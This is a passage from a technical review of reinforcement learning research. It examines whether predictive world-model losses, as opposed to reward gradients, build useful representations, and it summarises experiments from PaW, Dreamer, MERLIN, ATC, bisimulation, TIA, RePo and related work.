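This result conflicts with SPR's clear lead over DrQ, possibly because few of the losses Li and colleagues tested concern the effects of actions. The loss closest to SPR's predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, but it looks only one step ahead. Many of the others, including the one in CURL, compare versions of a single image, so an agent could not learn anything about transitions from them. The study is therefore stronger evidence against auxiliary losses in general than against predicting several steps ahead.

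### Testing what the prediction contributes

An auxiliary loss can raise scores without building a world model, as InFeR did with targets that contained no information about the game. A predictive loss may also act as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting accidental features of its data. An experimenter can test whether the content of a prediction matters by keeping the loss and making its targets wrong.

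Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, ran this control on language models that act in text environments. Their method, PaW, trains the model on reward and also to predict the text that the environment returns after each action, with both losses changing the same parameters. The weight on prediction is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}} ,$$

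where $\bar R$ is the average return over a group of attempts at one task and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. Prediction therefore has full weight when every attempt fails, and its weight shrinks as the agent succeeds more often.

The team compared correct targets with two kinds of wrong ones. In one control, they shuffled which observations went with which actions, so the text was realistic but followed the wrong actions. In the other, they replaced the text with random tokens. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

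| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Reward and correct next observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Reward and shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Reward and random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

With shuffled targets, the agent gained 2.2 points instead of 7.9 on ALFWorld and 0.6 instead of 8.0 on WebShop. The rest of the improvement depended on matching each action with its real result. This is better evidence than a higher score alone that the agent benefits from learning what its actions do, though it does not show what the model computes internally.

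The benefit was much larger when the agent rarely received reward. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on 4.0% of WebShop tasks after training on reward alone and on 62.2% with PaW. Training on reward alone had rarely produced successes to learn from. With the predictive loss, successful attempts began to appear after several training steps, and reward could then improve the policy further.

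PaW's results also depended on the form of the loss. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting text, PaW did worse than reward alone, scoring 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it pushes hardest on the tokens the model found least likely. On web pages, these include product codes and other text that nobody could predict. Lu and colleagues used $1-p$ instead, which makes the push on the model's output for a token with a probability of 0.01 a hundred times weaker. They also ignored any token whose probability was already above 0.2.

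Other groups have changed what the agent learns to predict. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains the policy to predict only selected parts of each observation. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) builds its targets from the agent's own statements of what it understands and what it is unsure about. It reports better results with these targets than with the whole observation, and argues that accurate predictions and good decisions are different goals.

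Researchers can also measure directly whether a predictive loss makes an agent better at predicting its environment. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava and colleagues trained language models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. Some models also learned to predict the terminal's output. The team tested how well all the models predicted the output in records of a larger model's sessions, so that none could do well just by remembering its own attempts.

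Training an 8-billion-parameter model on reward alone raised its success on held-out terminal tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but hardly changed its error in predicting what the terminal would print. With the added predictive loss, success reached 63.7%, and the error on sessions from the same tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07. However, the test measures only the predictions a model outputs, and reward never trained those outputs. A model could represent the result of a command internally without predicting the text accurately. The model had also learned a good deal about terminals before this training.

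Next, the team switched off the reward and trained their strongest 8-billion-parameter agent on prediction alone for up to 100 more steps. At best, its success rate rose by 3.8 points on tasks like those it had trained on and by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks, but on a set of harder terminal tasks even the best result was a drop of 3.9 points. Learning to predict can therefore change how an agent acts even without reward, at least if the agent has already been trained with reward. The change is not always useful. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave prediction four times its usual weight during joint training, some agents ended up in useless sessions whose output was easy to predict.

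### Prediction as a learning signal

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a world model for prediction instead of training the policy to predict. Their method, WM-PPO, adds three separate sets of trainable weights to the same frozen language model, one each for the policy, the value function and the world model. The only reward is 1 for completing a task within 40 steps, so the value function estimates the probability that the current policy will succeed.

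At each step, the policy proposes four responses and carries out the first. The world model predicts what the agent would observe after each proposed action, and the value function $V$ scores the predicted situation $\hat s_{t+1}(a)$:

$$\hat q_t(a) = V(\hat s_{t+1}(a)) .$$

If the task has ended in the predicted text, the score is 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then makes the action with the highest score more likely. If one of the four responses contains that action, that response receives an advantage of $\tfrac34 w$ and each of the others receives $-\tfrac14 w$. The weight $w$ depends on how reliable these score comparisons have recently been. To measure this, the agent returns to earlier points in its episodes, tries different actions and plays on to the end. The average of the four scores is also an extra training target for the value function.

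WM-PPO's prediction affects only the learning signal. The prediction loss changes only the world model's weights, and the policy's features change only through advantages that depend on reward, directly or through the value function. After training, the policy acts without the world model. In this respect WM-PPO is more like Dyna-Q, which used its table of transitions to improve its values, than like SPR or PaW. The shared base model learned to predict text before this training but stays frozen during it.

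The paper's comparisons separate several possible causes of the improvement. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a harder set of school science tasks. Each figure is an average of three runs, except the one for PaW, which comes from a single run.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (PPO) | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with the extra branches | 78.5% | 40.8% |
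| WM-PPO without the extra value target | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Full WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| Action values learned directly, no world model | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| PPO with PaW's next-observation loss | 85.4% | 35.6% |

On ALFWorld, WM-PPO gained 24 points over PPO, and 15 of them came from the extra branches, which let the agent try different actions from the same situation. On ScienceWorld, the branches added only 1.5 points, and most of the gain came from scoring predicted observations. PaW's loss, which does train the policy's features, came close to WM-PPO on ALFWorld but scored below plain PPO on ScienceWorld, even with the best of three loss weights.

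The agent with no world model is the most informative comparison. It keeps the four proposals and the reliability weights but learns the value of each action directly from returns, so it never predicts an observation. It scored 4.0 points below the matching version of WM-PPO on ALFWorld and 1.1 points below it on ScienceWorld, and its own runs varied by more than that. When Gao and colleagues sampled actions from the agents' policies instead of always taking the most likely one, the gap was about one point in both environments. The world model did make the clearest comparisons more reliable. On ScienceWorld, it favoured the action that turned out better in 85% of them, against 76% for the directly learned values. But much of the improvement seems to come from evaluating actions the agent did not take, which does not require predicting observations.

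## Experiments that block the reward gradient

WM-PPO kept its prediction loss from changing the policy's features. Other researchers have done the reverse, using a stop-gradient to keep the reward gradient out of the part of the agent that learns by prediction. In the maze, a stop-gradient between the policy and the encoder would let reward adjust only the layers that turn features into moves. If the agent still learned to reach the exit, the reward gradient could not have built its encoder. Comparing agents with and without an auxiliary loss is a weaker test, because the reward and auxiliary losses both change the encoder and either could have produced the useful features.

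If a component still develops when the reward gradient is blocked, it can develop without that gradient. The reward gradient might still help when it isn't blocked, or might even be enough to produce the component without the predictive loss. To find out, experimenters have to block the predictive loss as well. Reward also still influences the component in two other ways when its gradient is blocked, because the policy trained on reward determines what data the agent collects, and designers keep the setups that score well.

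### Encoders

CURL normally trains its encoder on both reward and a contrastive loss. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) also tested a detached version on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent moves simulated bodies. In this version, the value function's gradient stopped before the encoder's convolutional layers, which process the image. The detached version learned near-optimal policies on most tasks but did much worse at making a cheetah run.

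Both versions saw the same images, so information missing from the images can't explain the gap on the cheetah task. The contrastive loss probably left out something the value gradient would have added. The block was only partial, because the value gradient still trained the dense layers between the convolutional layers and the policy.

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, designed a contrastive loss meant to train the encoder alone. Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), matches each image with one from $k$ steps later in the same episode, after shifting both images slightly at random. It scores a pair of images by

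$$\text{sim} = p_t^\top W\, \bar c_{t+k}, \qquad p_t = c_t + h(c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is a compressed version of the encoder's features, $h$ is a small network that predicts how they will change, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The loss is InfoNCE, with the other images in the training batch as mismatched examples. Since $h$ has no information about the agent's actions, it can learn what usually comes next but not what each action does.

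In all six DeepMind Control tasks, an encoder trained only by ATC matched or outperformed one trained by reward, although the cheetah task needed twice as many ATC updates. The agent with the ATC encoder learned significantly faster in a task where it has to swing a pole upright and earns nothing until the pole is vertical.

On Atari, the detached encoder worked as well as reward training in five of eight games, but scores were lower in the other three, particularly Breakout and Space Invaders. Stooke and colleagues found that in a Breakout encoder that led to poor play, the strongest activations were around the paddle. When they added random shifts and changed the loss so that the encoder had to distinguish images only a few steps apart, the strongest activations moved towards the ball, as in an encoder trained by reward.

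The team also pretrained encoders on recordings of good play and then froze them. With these recordings, ATC matched the reward-trained agent even in Breakout, so an encoder trained with this loss can learn what the game requires from suitable images. But the recordings came from agents that had already learned from reward, so reward still influenced which images the encoder was trained on.

ATC's results in 3D environments are more relevant to sparse reward. In a laser tag game, the agent often sees its opponents but rarely tags one before it has learned to play. The agent trained on reward alone stayed at an average score of zero, while the agent with the ATC encoder learned to score. The contrastive loss could teach the encoder to represent opponents before the agent had tagged any.

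In the other environment, the agent explores a maze with a new layout in each episode and earns 10 points whenever it reaches a goal object. Here reward affected the encoder by another route. The agent rarely sees the goal early in training, so Stooke and colleagues chose images for ATC with probability

$$\text{priority} \propto 1 + \sum_{i=0}^{n} \gamma^i\, |r_{t+i}| .$$

An image from the moment the agent reaches the goal therefore enters training eleven times as often as one with no reward ahead. ATC beat reward training with these priorities, but did slightly worse when every image was equally likely to be chosen.

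The maze agent also has an LSTM memory, which still learned from reward. The encoder processes only one image at a time, so any record of a newly generated maze's layout has to be in the memory. ATC therefore shows that the encoder can be trained without the reward gradient, but it doesn't show whether the agent could learn to map a maze without it.

### Memory

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) extended the block to memory in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*. Their agent, MERLIN, has a predictor that writes to a memory and a policy that can only read from it. The policy's gradient never reaches the predictor.

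At each step, the predictor uses the history in memory to produce a probability distribution over a list of numbers $z_t$, which will represent the new situation. This distribution is called the prior. When the new observation $o_t$ arrives, the predictor corrects the prior to form another distribution, the posterior. It then draws $z_t$ from the posterior and stores it. One part of the loss trains $z_t$ to reconstruct the observation, which includes the image, the agent's velocity, its last action and its last reward. Another part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

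$$\text{KL}\left[\,q(z_t \mid \text{history}, o_t)\;\Vert\;p(z_t \mid \text{history})\,\right],$$

which measures how far the posterior $q$ is from the prior $p$. It is small when the predictor expected what it saw.

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with two agents trained on reward, one of which had a similar external memory. In the card game Memory, the agent turns over one card at a time and scores by finding matching pairs. MERLIN found an optimal strategy, while neither of the other agents could solve the game. In large 3D mazes, MERLIN returned to the goal more than twice as often per episode as the others. A small network trained to estimate the goal's position from MERLIN's predictor and memory had an average error of 1.67 units on a 15 by 15 grid, and was less accurate when it used the reward-trained agents instead.

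The reward-trained agents have trouble learning what to store partly because their gradient covers only a short window. In the 3D tasks, this window was 1.3 seconds, though episodes lasted up to six minutes. If storing an object's position leads to reward a minute later, the gradient cannot connect the reward to the storing. A predictive loss can train the agent to store the position as soon as it sees the object. The short window does not fully explain the difference, because in the card game the window covered the whole episode and the reward-trained agents still failed.

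One experiment tested whether MERLIN could remember objects before it needed them. The agent first collected apples in a T-shaped maze with a different object in each arm. It then collected more apples in a long corridor and returned to the maze, where a glass box displayed one of the two objects. The doors to both arms were now closed, and the agent could open only one to find the matching object. MERLIN learned to choose correctly, while the two reward-trained agents chose at random. All three agents repeated the task over many episodes, so they had the same incentive to remember the objects.

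But MERLIN did not block the reward gradient completely. The predictor also learned to estimate the return from $z_t$, so reward could still change what the agent stored. When Wayne and colleagues removed this estimate from the predictor, the agent performed worse or needed more data. When they gave the estimate a very small weight, $z_t$ became insensitive to reward and performance changed dramatically. MERLIN's memory could therefore do without the policy's gradient, but it benefited from the reward gradient that came through the return estimate. Wayne and colleagues also note that blocking the policy's gradient was not necessary, and that they did it to show that the predictor and the policy were independent.

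### A world model trained before the task

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a whole world model before using any reward. In their car-racing experiment, an agent took random actions for 10,000 episodes. From this data, one network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its memory of earlier steps. Together, the two networks had about 4.8 million parameters, and they never received the reward.

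A controller with 867 parameters then learned to drive using the frozen world model's features and memory. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the parameters by trying many variants and keeping those with high total reward, so the agent had no reward gradient. The world model's training data also did not come from a reward-trained policy.

The controller averaged 906 points over 100 races, above the 900 needed to solve the task. Earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had scored between about 590 and 650. When the controller could use only the compressed image, its score fell to 632, or 788 with an extra layer that gave it more parameters than the original controller. The predictive memory therefore raised the score beyond what compression alone achieved. The controller computed each action directly from the current features, without using the memory to plan.

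In a second experiment, the controller learned entirely inside the world model. The task, based on the video game Doom, was to avoid fireballs, and the reward was the number of steps survived. The model also learned to predict death, which is enough to determine this reward. Its predictions included randomness, which Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust. At the best setting, the controller survived for an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, above the 750 needed to solve the task.

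With almost no randomness, the controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. The monsters in this version of the model never fired, so the controller had nothing to learn from. What the controller learned thus depended directly on the transitions the model predicted.

Random play was enough here because the tasks were simple. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that in harder environments, an agent reaches some parts of the world only after it has learned to act well. Its world model then has to keep learning from new data, and researchers have to decide how the agent should collect that data.

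### How Dreamer learns

Dreamer learns its world model and its policy in alternation. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe the second version, DreamerV2. Like MERLIN, it has a prior and a posterior, but it also has a memory state $h_t$ that depends on the previous action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

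In the maze, $h_{t-1}$ and $z_{t-1}$ would represent the agent's current square. After the agent chooses "up", the model updates its memory to $h_t$ and predicts the next state, $\hat z_t$. It then uses the real image to compute a better-informed $z_t$. The memory update and the prediction together form a transition model, which can run without images once training has made the predictions accurate.

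For each step of recorded experience, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \text{KL}\left[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\right],$$

where $c_t$ records whether the episode continues and $\beta$ is 0.1 for Atari. The first three terms train the model to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and the end of the episode. The KL term trains the guess to match the informed version and also discourages the model from storing details that it could not have predicted.

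The policy and value function learn from imagined sequences. The world model starts from a state in recorded experience and predicts 15 steps ahead, while the policy chooses the actions and the reward predictor supplies the rewards. Over 200 million frames of an Atari game, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of images it received from the game. The world model stays fixed during this stage, so gradients from the policy and value function don't change it. The only reward gradient that reaches the model comes from the reward predictor.

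DreamerV2's scores are better evidence for a transition model than those of an agent that only uses predictive features, because its policy learns from the predicted results of actions that the agent has never taken in those situations. If the predictions were badly wrong, the policy would learn behaviour that failed in the real game. To keep them accurate, Hafner and colleagues normally make the KL term adjust the predicted state faster than the state inferred using the current image. The agent did better with this adjustment than without it in 44 of 55 games.

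### Blocking each gradient in Dreamer

Hafner and colleagues tested two agents on the 55 games. In one, they blocked the gradient from image reconstruction to the model states, and in the other, they blocked the gradient from reward prediction. In both cases, the blocked predictor could still learn from the model states without changing them. The team counted scores within 5% of each other as ties.

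| Blocked gradient | Games where the agent did better | Games where it did worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 3 | 51 | 1 |
| Reward prediction | 15 | 22 | 18 |

The unblocked agent's median score was 1.64 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 1. The median was 1.68 without the reward gradient and 0.04 without the image gradient. The mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18 without the reward gradient, but a few games with very high scores dominate the mean, and removing a minor normalisation step from the network lowered it by about as much. Hafner and colleagues prefer a measure that compares each score with the human world record and caps it there. On that measure, the unblocked agent scored 0.25 and the agent without the reward gradient scored 0.24.

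This is strong evidence that DreamerV2's world model did not need the reward gradient. Hafner and colleagues suggest that blocking it may have helped in some games because features not specific to past rewards can generalise better to new situations. However, many Atari games show the score on screen, so a model that reconstructs images may still learn something about reward.

The collapse without image gradients is weaker evidence that reward cannot train a model. Dreamer's design blocks gradients from the policy and the value function, so reward could reach the model only through a predictor of immediate reward. Rainbow, which learns its features from value errors without reconstructing images, had a median score of 1.47 after the same number of frames. MuZero learns its planning model from rewards and values, though with far more computation. The ablation shows that predicting immediate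 rewards cannot replace image gradients in Dreamer, but other agents can make better use of reward.

Most Atari games also give rewards fairly often. In Crafter, where rewards are sparser, Hauri and Zenke's variant without reconstruction did lose part of its score when they blocked the reward predictor's gradient.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3 and appeared in revised form in *Nature* in 2025, repeats the two-way test, but its block on reward gradients also covers gradients from predicting value. The paper reports that the agent relies mostly on its world model's unsupervised objective, whereas earlier algorithms often learned only from task-specific signals. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a specially designed sequence of easier tasks. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes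 to find diamonds, and every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found them within 100 million steps.

### Reward and the choice of data

In both versions of this test, reward can still affect the world model, because Dreamer's reward-trained policy determines what data the model trains on. In Minecraft, a policy that never gets past chopping wood collects no images of diamonds for the model to learn from.

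Training on recordings removes the agent's influence over its data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) does this with Dreamer 4, whose world model consists mainly of a 400-million-parameter tokenizer that compresses images and a 1.6-billion-parameter dynamics model that predicts how the compressed scene will change. The agent then practises inside this model without playing the real game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded experience, and it substantially outperformed an earlier agent, VPT, with a hundredth of the data.

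In the same paper, agents were trained to imitate recorded actions. Agents that started from the world model's features did better than agents that started from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, and agents trained from scratch. So a model trained to predict the game had learned features that help an agent choose actions, even when the agent does not practise inside the world model.

Dreamer 4's own reward-seeking behaviour cannot have shaped the recordings it was trained on. But the players who made them were presumably pursuing goals, so the data may still contain much more purposeful play than random actions would produce. Training on recorded data also doesn't by itself block the reward gradient. A full test would have to block that gradient and have the agent collect its data without following the task reward.

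### World models from curiosity

Plan2Explore, an agent from 2020, collects data without a task reward. Instead, it calculates an intrinsic reward from several small networks that each predict what will follow an action. The reward is higher when their predictions disagree, which tends to happen where the agent has little data, and falls as it gathers more. The agent trains a policy in imagination to seek this disagreement, and trains its world model on the data the policy collects. It can later use the same world model to learn a task.

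Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, apply this approach to DreamerV3 with 24 intrinsic rewards. Nine encourage curiosity, for example by rewarding the agent for transitions it predicts badly. Four encourage visits to rarely seen situations. The other eleven encourage competence, such as the ability to produce outcomes an observer could tell apart. The team combines these rewards with three ways of training the model's features: reconstruction, predicting the features of the next observation, and matching the model's state to the features of the current observation.

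During this pretraining, task reward could not affect the world model through gradients or data. A separate predictor learned the task reward from the model's states, but a stop-gradient kept the predictor's training from changing those states. The exploring policy received only the intrinsic reward. Gradients from the intrinsic drives did not reach the model either, so each drive could influence the model only through the experience it led the agent to collect.

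The team then trained a policy for each task inside the world model, using the predicted task reward, and tested it without any practice aimed at that task. Their first test covered 25 DeepMind Control tasks in which the agent observes the state of its body, such as its joint positions, instead of images. After a million steps of exploration, many drives led to scores that matched those of an agent trained on the task reward throughout. A usable transition model therefore required neither the reward gradient nor reward-directed data here. But the observations already described the body, so the model had less to learn than it would from images.

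Results were worse in Craftax, a fast reimplementation of Crafter, where the agent sees images and has to gather resources and combine them into tools. After five million steps, the best drive reached 51% of the score of the agent trained on the task reward. Many of the drives based on rare situations or competence did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to some Craftax achievements depending on long sequences of earlier ones. Images alone cannot explain it, because the team got good results from images with a simulated walker.

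The agent trained on task reward had both the reward gradient and the right data, so the comparison does not show which one the pretrained agent lacked. DreamerV2's ablation suggests that data matters more, since blocking the gradient made little difference when a reward-trained policy still chose what to explore. Agents without a task reward also had mixed results in a simulated kitchen, where one of the 24 drives led to a model good enough to open the microwave every time, but none led to success with a hinged cabinet.

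Keller and colleagues next removed the block and trained the agent with the task reward, which could now change the model and direct exploration. They kept the pretrained world model and its recorded experience but started with a new policy. After 500,000 steps in Craftax, the best pretrained agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. These counts leave out the five million steps of pretraining, so pretraining is worthwhile only if the agent can reuse its model for several tasks or if steps without a task are easy to collect.

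A further test supports the idea that the model lacked the right data. Keller and colleagues varied how long the new policy trained inside the frozen world model before practising in Craftax. Increasing this training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's first scores but reduced how much it gained from practice. With 500,000 updates, the first scores improved no further and the policy learned significantly less well in later practice. They suggest that the model represented familiar situations well but was poor at the transitions needed for further progress, so extra training made the policy more committed to what the model already covered.

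## Experiments in which prediction models the wrong things

In most of the experiments that blocked the reward gradient, nearly everything that moved on the screen mattered to the task, so a model that predicted the images well had most of what the policy needed. Cameras on robots and cars record a great deal that doesn't matter, such as clouds, shadows and television screens. Researchers imitate this by adding distractors to simulated tasks. A predictive loss can then train an accurate model of the wrong things, and several groups have used reward to correct this.

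### What a reconstruction loss counts

If an agent plays a ball game on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, a ball of 4 by 4 pixels covers 16 of the 7,056 pixels, or 0.23% of the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ball is white on black, a decoder that leaves out the ball adds 16 to the sum of squared errors. The other 7,040 pixels add just as much if each is wrong by 0.048.

On a plain background this hardly matters, because the decoder can learn the background once and the ball is the main thing left to encode. If a film plays behind the ball, the features must also encode new background information at every step. Reducing the typical background error from 0.10 to 0.08 lowers the loss by about 25, more than drawing the ball perfectly would. A network with limited room in its features can therefore get a lower loss by encoding the film more accurately and leaving out the ball, even if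 the reward depends on the ball.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, tested whether backgrounds use up a world model's capacity. They trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, using world models of half, normal and double size. Size made little difference with a simple background. With a complex one, scores were much lower but rose with each increase in size. Since the task required the same information in both cases, Fu and colleagues concluded that the extra capacity went into representing the background.

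*DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) measured how much performance drops when driving videos replace the plain backgrounds of DeepMind Control tasks. It compared Dreamer with two versions that do not reconstruct images: TPC, which uses a contrastive loss, and the paper's own method, DreamerPro. The table gives average scores over three runs, using test videos that the agents had not seen in training.

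| Task | Dreamer, plain | Dreamer, video | TPC, plain | TPC, video | DreamerPro, plain | DreamerPro, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 840 | 30 | 782 | 444 | 897 | 349 |
| Cup Catch | 967 | 88 | 948 | 477 | 961 | 493 |
| Finger Spin | 559 | 10 | 524 | 655 | 811 | 826 |
| Reacher Easy | 721 | 82 | 503 | 462 | 873 | 641 |
| Walker Run | 737 | 35 | 222 | 161 | 784 | 394 |

Dreamer lost between 89% and 98% of its score in the video setting, even though Deng and colleagues had raised the weight on reward prediction to 1,000 for every agent there to encourage the models to keep task-relevant information. A strong reward gradient therefore did not prevent the drop in a model that also had to reconstruct the video.

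### Distractors without a predictive loss

Distractors also hurt agents trained on reward alone, even though these agents have no loss that encourages them to reconstruct the background. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added video backgrounds, changing colours and a moving camera to six control tasks. It tested SAC and QT-Opt, two methods that learn action values from reward and have no predictive loss. In SAC, only the value function's gradient changes the encoder.

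With random image cropping, SAC averaged 836 points on the clean tasks, 270 with mild versions of all three distractions, and 89 with stronger ones. QT-Opt fell from 820 to 343 and then to 103. At the stronger setting, the agents barely beat an agent whose camera pointed away from the scene.

These agents coped better when only the background changed. With moving videos, they kept 63% to 87% of their clean scores, depending on the method and the number of videos. With a still background that changed between episodes, they kept 41% to 60%. Dreamer did far worse with its driving videos, but the tests are only loosely comparable. Deng and colleagues consider the suite's backgrounds easier because there are fewer videos and the ground stays visible in most tasks. Reward-trained encoders seem less vulnerable than reconstruction to background videos, but reward alone does not reliably filter out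 distractions.

### Bisimulation

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) uses reward to define which differences between images matter. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to bisimilar states. Two views of one maze square that differ only in the time on a wall clock are bisimilar, no matter how much their pixels differ.

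Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), turns this definition into a distance. For two observations $i$ and $j$, it trains the encoder to minimise

$$\left(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\!\left[\hat P(\bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\bar z_j, a_j)\right]\right)^2 ,$$

where $\hat P$ is a learned transition model that outputs a probability distribution over the next features, $W_2$ is a distance between two distributions, and the bars mark a stop-gradient. The distance between two sets of features should equal the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted difference in what comes next. Reward also reaches the encoder through the value function's gradient. A further loss trains the transition model and the encoder to predict the next features.

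With plain backgrounds, SLAC, an agent that reconstructs images, generally did best. When coloured circles drifted across the background, the other agents' performance began to fall while DBC's held steady, and with natural videos in the background DBC did substantially better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents on a simulated motorway, seen through five cameras. DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC trained on reward alone and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns its features by predicting rewards and transitions. Agents with a reconstruction or contrastive loss did poorly.

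The reward used in training determined which tasks DBC's features were useful for. An encoder trained while the agent learned to walk also worked for standing and running without further training. Zhang and colleagues point out that it would not work for picking up objects, because objects do not affect a reward for walking.

The training loss can also merge states that a policy has to distinguish, because it covers only the actions the agent took. If the maze agent always followed the shortest route, two squares equally far from the exit would lead to the same rewards. The target distance between them would then be zero, even if one required "up" and the other "left". Only the other losses could keep them apart.

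Later results are mixed. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) argues that DBC calculates the distance between predictions incorrectly, and cites evidence that DBC does poorly with unfamiliar distractors. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) corrects a bias in how such methods estimate distances. With this correction, bisimulation improved on image augmentation in some environments and made no difference in the rest.

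### Separating the task from the background

Fu and colleagues argue that reconstruction captures too much and reward prediction too little. If a humanoid robot is rewarded for moving forward, predicting its reward requires only the position of its centre of mass, but choosing its next action may require the position of every limb.

Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), keeps reconstruction but divides it between two world models. The task model draws an image $\hat o^+$, the distractor model draws another, $\hat o^-$, and a learned mask $M$ decides how much each contributes to each pixel:

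$$\hat o = M \odot \hat o^+ + (1-M) \odot \hat o^- .$$

Both models learn from the error in the combined image. The task model also learns to predict the reward. An extra predictor learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's features, and the distractor model learns to make that predictor fail. The distractor model must also reconstruct the whole image by itself, because otherwise it could satisfy its losses by storing nothing. The policy uses only the task model.

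TIA consistently outscored Dreamer and DBC on control tasks with driving videos. It also did much better than DreamerV2 on six Atari games, which Fu and colleagues had chosen because agents with world models did badly on them. In Robotank, the task model kept the crosshair and the radar and left out the textures. But TIA's best settings differed from one control task to another.

Denoised MDP (2022) sorts information by whether the agent's actions affect it and whether it bears on the reward. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), the method treats information as useful only if it meets both criteria, and separates this information from the rest with a penalty based on mutual information. It therefore tends to miss things that affect the reward but that the agent cannot control, such as a lamp whose colour determines which move is rewarded.

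Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, removed reconstruction and made reward prediction the only reason to store anything from an image. RePo keeps Dreamer's prior $p$ and posterior $q$, formed before and after seeing the new image. Training maximises

$$\sum_t \ln p(r_t \mid z_t) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \sum_t \text{KL}\left[\,q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\right] < \epsilon .$$

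The next frame of an unfamiliar film is unpredictable, so storing it pushes the posterior away from the prior and uses up the budget $\epsilon$. The model has to reserve that budget for information that helps to predict reward, which can include the colour of an unpredictable lamp.

RePo outperformed Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDP and DBC on six control tasks with video backgrounds. TIA and Denoised MDP sometimes separated out the background, but their results varied widely. Zhu and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random YouTube videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer never did. A decoder trained afterwards on RePo's features could reconstruct a simulated robot but little of the background. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the transition model covers only what matters for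 one task, and they suggest predicting several different rewards at once.

### Dreamer without reconstruction

DreamerPro replaces reconstruction with a kind of classification, so the world model does not have to reproduce every pixel. It learns a set of typical feature patterns, assigns each image to a mixture of them, and trains the world model's state to predict that assignment. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* describes DreamerPro's features as not informed by reward, but this is hard to reconcile with DreamerPro's training objective, which includes reward prediction. With video backgrounds, the reward prediction loss had a weight of 1,000. DreamerPro's good scores are therefore not evidence that a model can filter out irrelevant detail without reward.

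*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) trains the world model to predict the reward, the end of the episode, the value and the action the agent has just taken. A decoder still produces images for inspection, but a stop-gradient keeps it from changing the features. MuDreamer was more robust to video backgrounds than DreamerV3, TPC and DreamerPro. Reward shapes its features through the reward and value predictions. Predicting the action needs no reward, and Burchi and Timofte found it particularly useful when rewards were extremely sparse.

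That did not carry over to Crafter. In Hauri and Zenke's test, MuDreamer scored 7.3% there, about half of Dreamer's score. They suggest that actions provide only a weak signal in this game. Their own self-predicting Dreamer-CDP matched Dreamer, and they quote a published score of 4.7% for DreamerPro.

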